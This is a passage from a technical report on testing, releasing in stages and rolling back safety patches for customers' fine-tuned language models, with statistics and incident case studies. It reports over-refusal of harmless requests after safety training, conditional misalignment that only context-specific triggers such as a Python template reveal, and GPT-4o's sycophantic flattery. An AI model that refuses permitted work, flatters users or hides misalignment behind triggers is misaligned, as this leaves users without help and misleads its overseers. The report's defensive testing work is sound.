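| Right before the patch | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Wrong before the patch | 50 | 100 | 150 |
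| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, but the model now gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right. The negative flip rate measures this loss:

negative flip rate = answers that went from right to wrong ÷ answers that were right before

In this example, the rate is 40 ÷ 850, or 4.7%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 4%, so the rates for two patches are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

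The owner should read the 40 answers that the patch turned from right to wrong. If they are scattered across many topics, the patch may be acceptable. If 30 of them are about refunds, the patch has broken the refund service, even though overall accuracy went up. The improvement in accuracy may also be due to chance. The patch corrected 50 answers and spoiled 40, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

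Some answers go from right to wrong after a patch only because the model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, the owner can run the unpatched model twice and count the answers that go from right to wrong between the runs. If 25 do, and 40 went from right to wrong after the patch, the patch probably accounts for only about 15 of the 40. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but users may run the model at a higher setting.

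### Predicting which answers will break

Testing would take less work if the provider could predict which answers a patch was likely to spoil. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would predict this in six pairs of older and newer open models. In one regression, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Some of the signals they tried come from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for instance by the probability each assigns to the same text.

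Each signal's score is how often it ranked a lost answer as riskier than one that was not lost, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 across five updates, but only for questions the old model had answered correctly. Identifying those questions requires an answer key, and without it the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparing the old and new models helped more often on programming and harder maths. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

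Testing only the hard cases isn't enough either. In multiple-choice tests, most losses came from questions on which the old model had been unsure. But in one programming test, the old model's confidence predicted losses little better than guessing, with scores from 0.44 to 0.64. That test was small, with only 10 to 17 lost answers per update.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best case they describe, this caught 29.4% of the losses and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. A provider should be careful about doing this with a safety patch, because the old model has the weakened refusals. An earlier method, MUSCLE (2024), is instead designed to prevent the losses by training an adapter that makes the new version more compatible with the old one.

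All this work concerns ordinary version updates, which probably change a model more than a safety patch does. Still, if prediction is this unreliable for well-known public tests, a provider has little reason to trust it for a customer's private task and has to run the test cases instead.

### What to test, and who can do it

A provider can run the tests in the order below and stop as soon as the patch fails one badly. If the engineers then change the patch, for instance by lowering its strength to recover task accuracy, they need to start again from the first test.

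| Test | Compare the result with | Who can run it if the customer's data are private |
|---|---|---|
| The reported failure | The unpatched model | The provider, if the report includes the full input |
| Other kinds of harm | The unpatched model and the base model | The provider |
| The customer's task | The unpatched model | The customer |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | The unpatched model and the base model | The provider for public lists, the customer for its own field |
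| Longer conversations and use of tools | The unpatched model | The provider for conversations, the customer for its own tools |
| Old failures | The last version that passed | Whoever holds the original inputs |

A customer that runs the model on its own machines has to do all of this itself. The provider can at least publish the test lists and scoring software with the patch.

A single refusal after the patch doesn't show that the patch fixed the reported failure. If the model gave the bad answer one time in ten before the patch, and the patch changed nothing, ten tries would still miss it 35% of the time. The tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester should also reword the request and translate it into the other languages the customer's users speak.

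**Other kinds of harm.** The provider should use more than one list of harmful requests, because results can differ between lists. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used safety examples to protect Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The model's harmful response rate averaged 1.1% on one list, well below the base model's 5.8%, but 4.7% on another, slightly above the base model's 4.1%. Guo and colleagues measured how well a few safety examples restored refusals, but they measured harmful answers on only one list. This part of the suite should also include jailbreaks, and innocent questions that might expose emergent misalignment.

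**The customer's task.** Some repairs sharply reduce accuracy on the customer's task, so the patched model has to be tested on it. The customer can do this without handing over its data. The provider makes the patched and unpatched versions available, and the customer runs its own cases through both and sends back only the four counts from the middle of the table above, which reveal nothing about the content of the cases. A customer without an answer key can list the answers that changed and read a sample of them. The provider could also write artificial cases from a description of the task, but these would probably miss the odd requests that real users make. If the customer does nothing, the only remaining evidence is how the patched model behaves on live traffic.

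**Longer conversations and tools.** Most of the repair tests described so far used single requests. In real use, someone can split a harmful request across several messages, or repeat it with a new excuse after a refusal. A model that can use tools needs a test that records its actions as well as its words, because it might write a refusal and still run the requested database query. It might also refuse halfway through a harmless job and leave a record partly changed. The customer can run these tests on a copy of its system filled with invented data.

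**Old failures.** Every failure that the provider has fixed should become a permanent test case, stored with its standing instructions and settings. The Linux chains show why, and so do learned prefixes, where adding repairs for bias and refusals undid most of the toxicity repair. Some old cases will need to be removed, such as a test that requires a model to refuse to discuss cryptocurrency after a bank has persuaded the provider that its model should discuss it.

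### Over-refusal

The fourth test in the table needs the most care, because a patch can fail it badly while doing well on all the others. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give the clearest figures. They fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. In some runs, they added 500 safety examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones) to the 5,000 examples for each task.

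They used the safety examples in two ways. One was to train the model to give the supplied answers, which were refusals for the harmful requests and helpful replies for the others. The other was distillation, which trains the model to keep giving each possible next token the same score as the base model does. The table gives the harmful response rate and the share of harmless requests refused in two sets, OR-Bench's hard subset and XSTest. All figures are per cent, averaged over three orders of the tasks:

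| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: OR-Bench | Mistral: XSTest | Llama: harmful | Llama: OR-Bench | Llama: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
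| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

With the supplied answers, Mistral almost stopped answering harmful requests, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones in OR-Bench. Its scores on the three tasks hardly changed, and the code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method the researchers used. A customer who tested only the task would therefore not have noticed that the model was refusing harmless requests.

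The measured increase in refusals also depends on which harmless requests are tested. On OR-Bench, Llama's refusal rate rose only from 72.4% to 77.2%, because the base model already refused most of those requests. On XSTest it rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Both sets consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so neither result shows how often the model would refuse ordinary users.

The base Llama model refuses 72.4% of the OR-Bench requests, and the fine-tuned model refuses 11.1%. If a patch restored the base model's behaviour exactly, the provider would consider the repair complete, but the customer would see a large regression. The table of tests therefore compares the patched model's over-refusal with that of both versions. The provider and the customer should agree beforehand how much of the base model's caution to restore.

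Including more harmless requests among the safety examples helps somewhat. When they made up 50% of Mistral's 500 examples instead of 30%, the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench was 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but the share of harmful requests it answered was 1 to 6 points higher. The researchers tested this with only two task orders.

In all these runs the safety examples were part of the customer's training, so the figures don't measure the effect of a patch applied afterwards. But several of the patches described earlier also train on refusals, some on very few different ones, so over-refusal is an obvious risk for those patches.

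In the same study, checking only the model's internals would have led a provider to choose the less safe of two models, which is a reason not to replace these tests with such a check. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which earlier research had linked to refusal, and measured how far fine-tuning rotated it. In Mistral, distillation left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the base model, yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on the supplied answers rotated the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718, and the model answered 1%.

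### What a clean result proves

Suppose a patched model refuses all 330 harmful requests in the test. Its true harmful response rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 330 requests, this gives about 0.9%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. The last column applies the limit to the help desk from the earlier example, which receives 500 harmful requests a month:

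| Requests tested, with no failures | True rate could be as high as | Harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 330 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Before the repair, the help desk gave about 30 harmful answers a month, so even the 330-request test would show a clear improvement if real requests resembled the test. The calculation is valid only if the 330 requests are a random sample of what users ask, which is a strong assumption. A test made of direct requests in English gives no limit for jailbreaks, other languages or conversations of ten messages. Near-duplicates also provide less evidence than separate requests. If the list contains 33 requests, each reworded ten times, the limit may be closer to the 9% that 33 separate requests would give.

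The limit also fails if the provider used the same requests to build or adjust the patch. An engineer who tries the patch at eight strengths and keeps the one with no failures has partly fitted the patch to the list. The provider needs a second list for the final test and should replace it after a few uses.

Testing many models produces some clean results by luck. If a provider had 200 patched models, each with a true failure rate of 0.9%, about ten would still pass with no failures. With a pass mark above zero, a model can also pass when its true rate is over the limit. If the limit is 5%, a model that answers 16 of the 330 requests passes with a measured rate of 4.8%, but its true rate could be about 7%. The provider could retest such borderline models with more requests.

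Testing for over-refusal needs much larger samples because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose the patched help desk answers all 500 ordinary requests in a test. Its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 of the 100,000 harmless requests it receives each month. To lower that upper limit to 50 a month, the tester would need about 6,000 requests with no refusals. But ordinary requests are easy to collect, and checking for a refusal takes less judgment than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

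The same arithmetic limits what a small customer can learn about its own task. If the unpatched model got 170 of the customer's cases right and the patched model also gets all 170 right, the negative flip rate could still be about 1.7%.

### Faults that hide from the test

Some faults appear only in particular contexts, and a larger sample of the usual requests won't find them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a repair described earlier, in which training on ordinary good answers reverses emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They tested the result with eight open-ended questions, each asked 100 times.

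After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers then added a standing instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure-code data. This raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none. A rate this low is easy to miss. Even a tester who knew about the Python format would have a 26% chance of seeing no misaligned answers in 330 tries, and would need about 730 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

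The gap was far wider when the bad examples were mixed with good ones from the start, which may be closer to customers' data. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 22.3% with the Python instruction. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

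Dubiński and colleagues also revised the earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code for a computer security class seemed unaffected. When the researchers put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

A tester who knows the customer's training data can add its layout, typical phrases and subject matter to innocent questions. For a model trained on insurance claims, that might mean asking for life advice in the form of a claims report. The customer can do this without showing anyone its data. The provider may not know which contexts to try, but it can ask the customer for a blank template and a short list of topics. These would have been enough to find the faults in the Python and fish experiments, but they would not reveal a trigger that appears in only a few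 training examples and that nobody remembers adding.

### Faults that return after more training

A patched model can pass every test and still become unsafe when the customer next fine-tunes it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their two models on the three harmless tasks in all six possible orders. Without safety examples, Llama's harmful response rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, and ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. When science questions came first, the rate was only 10.4% after that task, but when they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A customer therefore can't assume that a dataset that did little harm before will be safe to use again.

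When the researchers included safety examples in every job, using both the supplied answers and distillation, Llama's average rate after three jobs was 1.1%. Its refusals on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 10.4%. A provider that adds safety examples to every job should therefore test for over-refusal each time.

These models started from the ordinary base model, so the results don't show whether a repaired model is more fragile than one that never needed repair. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) made that kind of comparison for a different repair, which trains models to stop following certain cues in their prompts. After 125 further training steps on harmless instructions, all the repaired models followed the cues more often, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also followed the cues more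 often after the same training. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the Gemma results were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent relapse therefore seems to have been an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that repeated repairs become less effective. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful training and repair of Llama 3.1 for five rounds. The share of unsafe answers left after each repair tended to rise.

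A provider can check whether a patch is fragile before releasing it. It fine-tunes copies of the patched model and the base model on the same harmless public dataset, and measures each copy's refusals before and after. It should repeat the comparison with several random seeds. If the patched copy loses many more of its refusals than the base copy, the patch is fragile, and the provider should expect to reapply it after every training job. If both lose about the same amount, a different patch may not help much, and the provider would do better to change how it trains customers' models.

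## Releasing a patch in stages and rolling it back

A patch that passes its tests can still fail in use, because tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. In a staged release, the provider patches a few models first and continues only if they behave well. If they don't, the provider rolls them back to their previous versions.

### The steps

For models that the provider hosts, a release could go like this:

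1. Set the limits. Before seeing any results, the provider decides how much worse each measure can get before it stops the release.
2. Run the patched model on copied traffic. The service sends each real request to both versions, but the user sees only the unpatched version's answer.
3. Patch a small group of models for real.
4. Wait until those models have handled enough requests for a fault to show.
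5. Compare the results with the limits. If the models are within them, patch a larger group and wait again. If not, roll back and look for the cause.

Testing a patched model on copied traffic exposes it to odd requests that no test writer would invent, and users never see the patched model's bad answers. But it roughly doubles the computing cost, and some customers won't allow it because it creates a second set of answers to private requests. It works poorly for long conversations, since the user's next message responds to the old model's answer. If the model can use tools, the provider has to disconnect the patched copy from them, or a customer's order might go through twice.

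For the 200 failing models in the earlier example, the limits might be a maximum harmful response rate of 5% on a fresh list of requests and a maximum rise of half a percentage point in refusals of ordinary requests. A clinic might want a stricter limit on refusals. Setting limits early matters because a team that has spent weeks on a patch can usually find a reason to accept a result slightly over them.

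### How many models to patch first

Suppose the patch breaks 5% of the models, or about 10 of the 200. If the provider patches k models chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them breaks is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

With 20 models, this is 64%, so the provider would have about one chance in three of seeing nothing wrong. It would need 59 models for a 95% chance. The table gives the chance for other rates of breakage:

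| Models patched first | 1% break | 5% break | 20% break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes a very large pool of models. If exactly 10 of the 200 break, the chance of catching at least one is slightly higher, at 66% with 20 models, and 51 models are enough for 95%. The formula also assumes that faults are independent. A flaw in a shared adapter that affects every model would show up in the first one. Faults that depend on a customer's task or data are harder to catch.

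The provider might patch 20 models, then 40 more, then the remaining 140. If it notices every break and stops after the first group with a break, about two models will break on average, compared with ten if it patches all 200 at once.

One break in the first 20 models is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, which would be 50 of the 200 models. The provider should roll back the broken model and find the cause before widening the release. If the cause is something unusual in that customer's data, the provider can probably go ahead with the other models.

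Choosing the first group at random makes the arithmetic simple, but a deliberate mix may reveal more faults. If all ten models that the patch would break work in Vietnamese, a random 20 could easily include none of them. The first group should include each main language and type of task, both adapters and fully fine-tuned models, and at least one model that uses tools.

### How long to wait

The arithmetic also assumes that someone notices each break. If the provider notices only half of them during the wait, the chance of seeing one among 20 models falls from 64% to 40%, and the provider would need 119 models to raise it to 95%.

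Measuring the wait in requests makes more sense than measuring it in days. Suppose the patch makes a model wrongly refuse 1% of ordinary requests. The model would have to handle about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of wrongly refusing at least one. The help desk from the earlier example, with 100,000 harmless requests a month, would handle that many in about two hours. A tool that receives 50 requests a week would take six weeks.

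Harmful requests are rarer. If the patch had failed completely and the help desk still answered 6% of them, there would be a 95% chance of at least one bad answer in 49 harmful requests, which is about three days of traffic. The small team's SQL model receives two harmful requests a month, so the provider will learn little about its refusals by waiting and has to rely on test requests.

Waiting between stages also lets the models that have not yet received the patch keep giving harmful answers. The help desk model gives about one a day. If it is in the last group and the provider waits a week after each of the first two, it will give about 14 more before it gets the patch. The provider can reduce this number by putting some of the most exposed models in the first group and a temporary filter on the rest.

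### Updates that went wrong

One of the following incidents involves security software, and the others involve general-purpose AI services, where the company controls every copy. None involves a customer's fine-tuned model, but they are still useful evidence of how faults get past tests and how long companies take to reverse them.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update was live for 78 minutes. More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

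CrowdStrike already had a staged release process, but this update did not go through it. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike classed rules for spotting new kinds of attack as configuration data, not code, and released them by a separate route designed for speed. The rules reached machines worldwide as soon as those machines were online. A model provider could make the same distinction, releasing new weights in stages but sending a new filter or system prompt to everyone at once because it seems minor.

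The July rules passed the checks because all the earlier testing had missed a fault in the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule that made the program read a 21st input when it had only 20. Earlier rules of the same type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike trusted the new rules partly because a stress test in March and four earlier releases had gone well, but none of these could have revealed the fault. Twenty successful patches to English-language models would likewise be poor evidence that a patch to a Vietnamese-language model will work.

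Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay online long enough to receive the correction, and CrowdStrike did not report about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July, ten days later. A provider that hosts its customers' models can restore the old version for all of them. Customers who run their own models have to reinstall the old version themselves, and some will take a long time.

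CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups of machines, collecting data for a period after each step. Customers can also choose where and when to install the rules.

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of the company's other tests looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, on 24 and 25 April.

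The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the product each week.

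User ratings could mislead a provider about a safety patch in much the same way. Someone who asks for help with a fraud will be more satisfied with help than with a refusal. Ratings from an A/B test might therefore reveal over-refusal, but they will tend to favour the unpatched model. The provider needs a separate measure of harmful answers, with its own limit.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. In 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Stopping before release is much easier than rolling back, because no one loses a version they already use.

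Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025 because of three bugs in the software that runs them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service distributed requests made this far more common, and in the worst hour the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests.

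On 25 August, the company introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other affected how the models chose their next token.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries changes on small groups first, but these checks did not catch the bugs in time. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores hardly fell. If 0.8% of requests were affected, a test of 330 would include only two or three of them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Providers of customized models are likely to face tighter limits, because the conversations belong to their customers.

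The company did not roll back every affected model at the same time. It restored Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours, according to the notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Sonnet 4 apparently had the same fault for five more days, until 2 September. After rolling back one model, a provider should use its inventory to find the others that received the same change.

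A simple check might have caught some of these faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. For a safety patch, an equally simple check would confirm that every server has loaded the right version.

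**Claude Code, March and April 2026.** Anthropic had similar trouble with its programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the trouble to three changes to the software around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn too. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

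The short-answer instruction is the closest of these to a safety patch, because a provider might repair a model by adding a few lines to its system prompt. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regressions. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found that the instruction had lowered one score by 3% for two models.

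The bug that cleared old reasoning got through code reviews, automatic tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only conversations that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic now plans longer waits, broader tests and gradual releases for changes that might make the models less capable. A provider with a safety patch and a new prompt ready should release them separately, or it may not be able to tell which one caused a complaint.

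The table shows how long each fault lasted before the company reversed or fixed it:

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike crash | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | 05:27 UTC | 78 minutes |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September | 3 to 8 days |
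| Claude, choice of token | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 10 to 18 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The fix for the bug that sent requests to the wrong servers first went out on 4 September and did not reach every platform until 18 September. Companies may be more likely to write up faults that took a long time to find, so these durations could be longer than usual. Even so, a wait of a day or two between groups looks too short to catch a subtle fault from complaints alone.

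### What a rollback requires

A patch is easiest to remove when it is an adapter that the host stores in a separate file from the customer's change. The host stops loading the patch, and the customized model runs as it did before. If the repair alters the customer's own adapter, as retraining on a single refusal may do, the host needs a copy of that adapter from before the repair.

To roll back a patch that has been merged into the weights, the host needs either the old checkpoint or the exact difference between the old and new weights. Subtracting the original patch may not be enough, because computers round the result when they store it. In bf16, a common 16-bit format for model weights, the nearest values to 1 are about 1.0078 and 0.9961. Suppose a weight is 1 and the patch adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1. If an engineer later subtracts 0.003, the result is 0.997, which rounds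 to 0.9961 instead of returning to 1. Billions of these errors could make the restored model behave slightly differently from the one the customer approved.

To avoid this, the host can subtract the old stored weights from the new ones and keep the difference at higher precision. Keeping the old checkpoint is simpler. An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 200 full copies would need 3.2 terabytes. Keeping the old checkpoint is especially important with SafeLoRA and other methods that discard part of the customer's change, because nobody can reconstruct the discarded part from the repaired model.

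Restoring the weights may also leave the rest of the system in the wrong state. Suppose a provider makes these changes to one model:

| Version | Customer's weights | Patch | System prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | None | Old | None |
| 2 | Original | None | Old | Temporary |
| 3 | Original | Adapter | New | None |

Version 2 of a model might add a filter as a stopgap, and version 3 might replace it with a patch and a new prompt. If version 3 fails and an engineer removes only the patch, the model will run with the new prompt and no filter, a combination nobody has tested. Returning to version 2 also restores the filter. Each version number should therefore cover the weights, patch, prompt and filter together. The Claude incidents are a good reason to record the version of the serving software too.

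Removing an old safeguard can be risky even after a repair seems to have worked. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for an occasional error in how Claude chose tokens. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. A provider that has patched a model's weights should keep the temporary filter running for a while and treat its removal as a separate release.

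The provider should test the rollback on a few models before it is needed. CrowdStrike added rollback testing to its plans after the crash. The provider should also keep the old version for at least two or three months, because one of the faults above lasted 34 days. If the customer fine-tunes the patched model during that time, going back to the old checkpoint will discard that training. Removing only the patch would keep the training, but the customer trained the new weights with the patch in place, so the result needs testing like any new model.

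### When a rollback brings back the harm

Rolling back a software update usually returns users to a version that worked reasonably well, but when the update is a safety patch, the older version also gives the harmful answers that the patch was meant to stop. The provider has to decide whether returning to that version is better than keeping the faulty patch.

Suppose the patch stops nearly all the help desk's harmful answers but makes it refuse 5% of harmless requests. The filter figures below use the rates quoted earlier for versions of Llama Guard, which rejected 1.37% of harmless instructions and missed about 6.6% of harmful requests:

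| Action | Harmful answers a month | Harmless requests blocked or unanswered a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty patch | Close to 0 | 5,000 |
| Roll back | 30 | Close to 0 |
| Roll back and add a filter | 2 | 1,370 |
| Shut the model down | 0 | 100,000 |

Rolling back and adding a filter looks like the best choice here. The estimate of two harmful answers is optimistic, though, because requests that get past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter. If the patch refused only 1% of harmless requests, it would block fewer than the filter does, and the provider might do better to leave the patch in place while preparing a corrected one. A filter that covers only the topics on which the model fails could also block fewer harmless requests.

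The provider should have the filter running before it removes the patch, so that the model is never without protection. OpenAI did something similar when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night and started the slower rollback on Monday.

Operators can also restrict use of the model. If most harmful requests come from anonymous visitors, requiring people to sign in could prevent many of them, although some ordinary users would leave. Operators could remove a model's access to tools that issue refunds or change records, while still letting it answer questions. The small team's SQL model gives less than one harmful answer a month, so rolling it back without a filter may be acceptable.

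Shutting the model down makes sense when a single answer could do serious damage, for example by giving workable instructions for a weapon, and no available filter reliably blocks such answers. The customer then needs a replacement, and an unmodified base model with the customer's instructions may be good enough for a few days. It will do the task less well, but its refusals will be intact.

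## How long customers take to adopt a patch

A provider that hosts its customers' models can finish a staged release in a few weeks, because nobody else has to do anything. When customers run the models themselves, each customer has to hear about the patch, test it and install it after it is released. During this time, called the adoption lag, the customer's model keeps giving the harmful answers that the patch would stop.

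No one seems to have measured how long customers take to adopt safety patches for customized models. The closest evidence is about applications that had to move off a retired model. There is much more evidence on patch adoption for ordinary software.

### Imposed and optional patches

A host can patch all 200 failing models in the earlier example without asking anyone, but some customers will object. Suppose a clinic has spent two months checking its model's answers and a doctor has approved the results. If the host changes the model overnight, the clinic's records describe a model it no longer runs. The patch may also have made some answers worse, and the clinic would want to find those before patients see them.

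Silent changes also make faults harder to trace. If the model's answers get worse after one, the customer's engineers will probably look first at their own software. A program that expects a database query from the model may crash when it gets a refusal.

On the other hand, a customer who declines a patch puts other people at risk, such as the victims of a fraud the model helps someone plan. A reasonable compromise is to announce the patch, offer the old and new versions side by side for a fixed period, and then switch every customer who has not reported a regression. For the help desk, which gives 30 harmful answers a month, a 30-day period would allow about 30 more harmful answers, or perhaps two with a temporary filter. If the model is giving out workable instructions for a weapon, the provider should impose the patch at once and deal with complaints afterwards.

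With downloaded weights, every patch is optional, including the urgent ones.

### Version pinning and automatic upgrades

Customers who want to avoid silent changes can pin the model, which means naming a fixed version in the code that calls it. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, contrast "gpt-4o", an alias that OpenAI can point at newer weights, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which always refers to the same weights. The weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice.

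Mahmoudi and colleagues used a tool to search 200 open-source Python systems and found unpinned model names in 72 of them. They checked 23 of the matches by hand and confirmed 22, but did not estimate how many cases the tool missed. If a provider released a safety patch by pointing an existing alias to the patched model, systems like these would receive it immediately, and their owners might never know. Customers who had pinned the version would keep the old behaviour until they edited their code.

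Hosts also offer upgrade settings. Microsoft has three for standard deployments. The last column below shows what each would mean for a safety patch if the host released it as a new version:

| Setting | When the model changes | Effect on a safety patch |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to each new default | When Microsoft makes a newer version the default | The customer gets it without doing anything |
| Upgrade at retirement | When the current version retires | The customer may wait more than a year |
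| Never upgrade | Never, and the deployment stops working at retirement | The customer has to switch by hand |

Customers who pay for reserved capacity always have to switch versions by hand. Those who use preview models cannot stay on an old version. Microsoft gives them at least 30 days' notice and then either upgrades them or shuts the model down.

An automatic upgrade can be a much larger change than a safety patch. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1, a model from a different generation. A customer that turned off automatic upgrades to avoid such a large change might still want a small repair to the version it had tested. Providers could offer a separate setting for safety patches.

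They would also need to change what they promise. Microsoft states that the weights of a generally available model are fixed, and that security patches to the software running it do not affect its outputs. A safety patch is meant to change outputs, so under those terms it would have to be a new version or a filter outside the model. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice because of a security or compliance problem, but the customer would then lose the model.

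### What developers do when a model retires

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired models or services from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the changes that matched an official announcement, 3,933 concerned retirements that had already taken effect, and developers made 72% of these after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of 300 matched changes and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the late share to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

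The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the changes made after shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a failing product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and left its name in the code, so a late change does not always mean that the application broke.

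Longer notice went with fewer late changes. These are some of the retirements, with shares that Kim did not correct for false matches:

| Model or service | Days of notice | Changes counted | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
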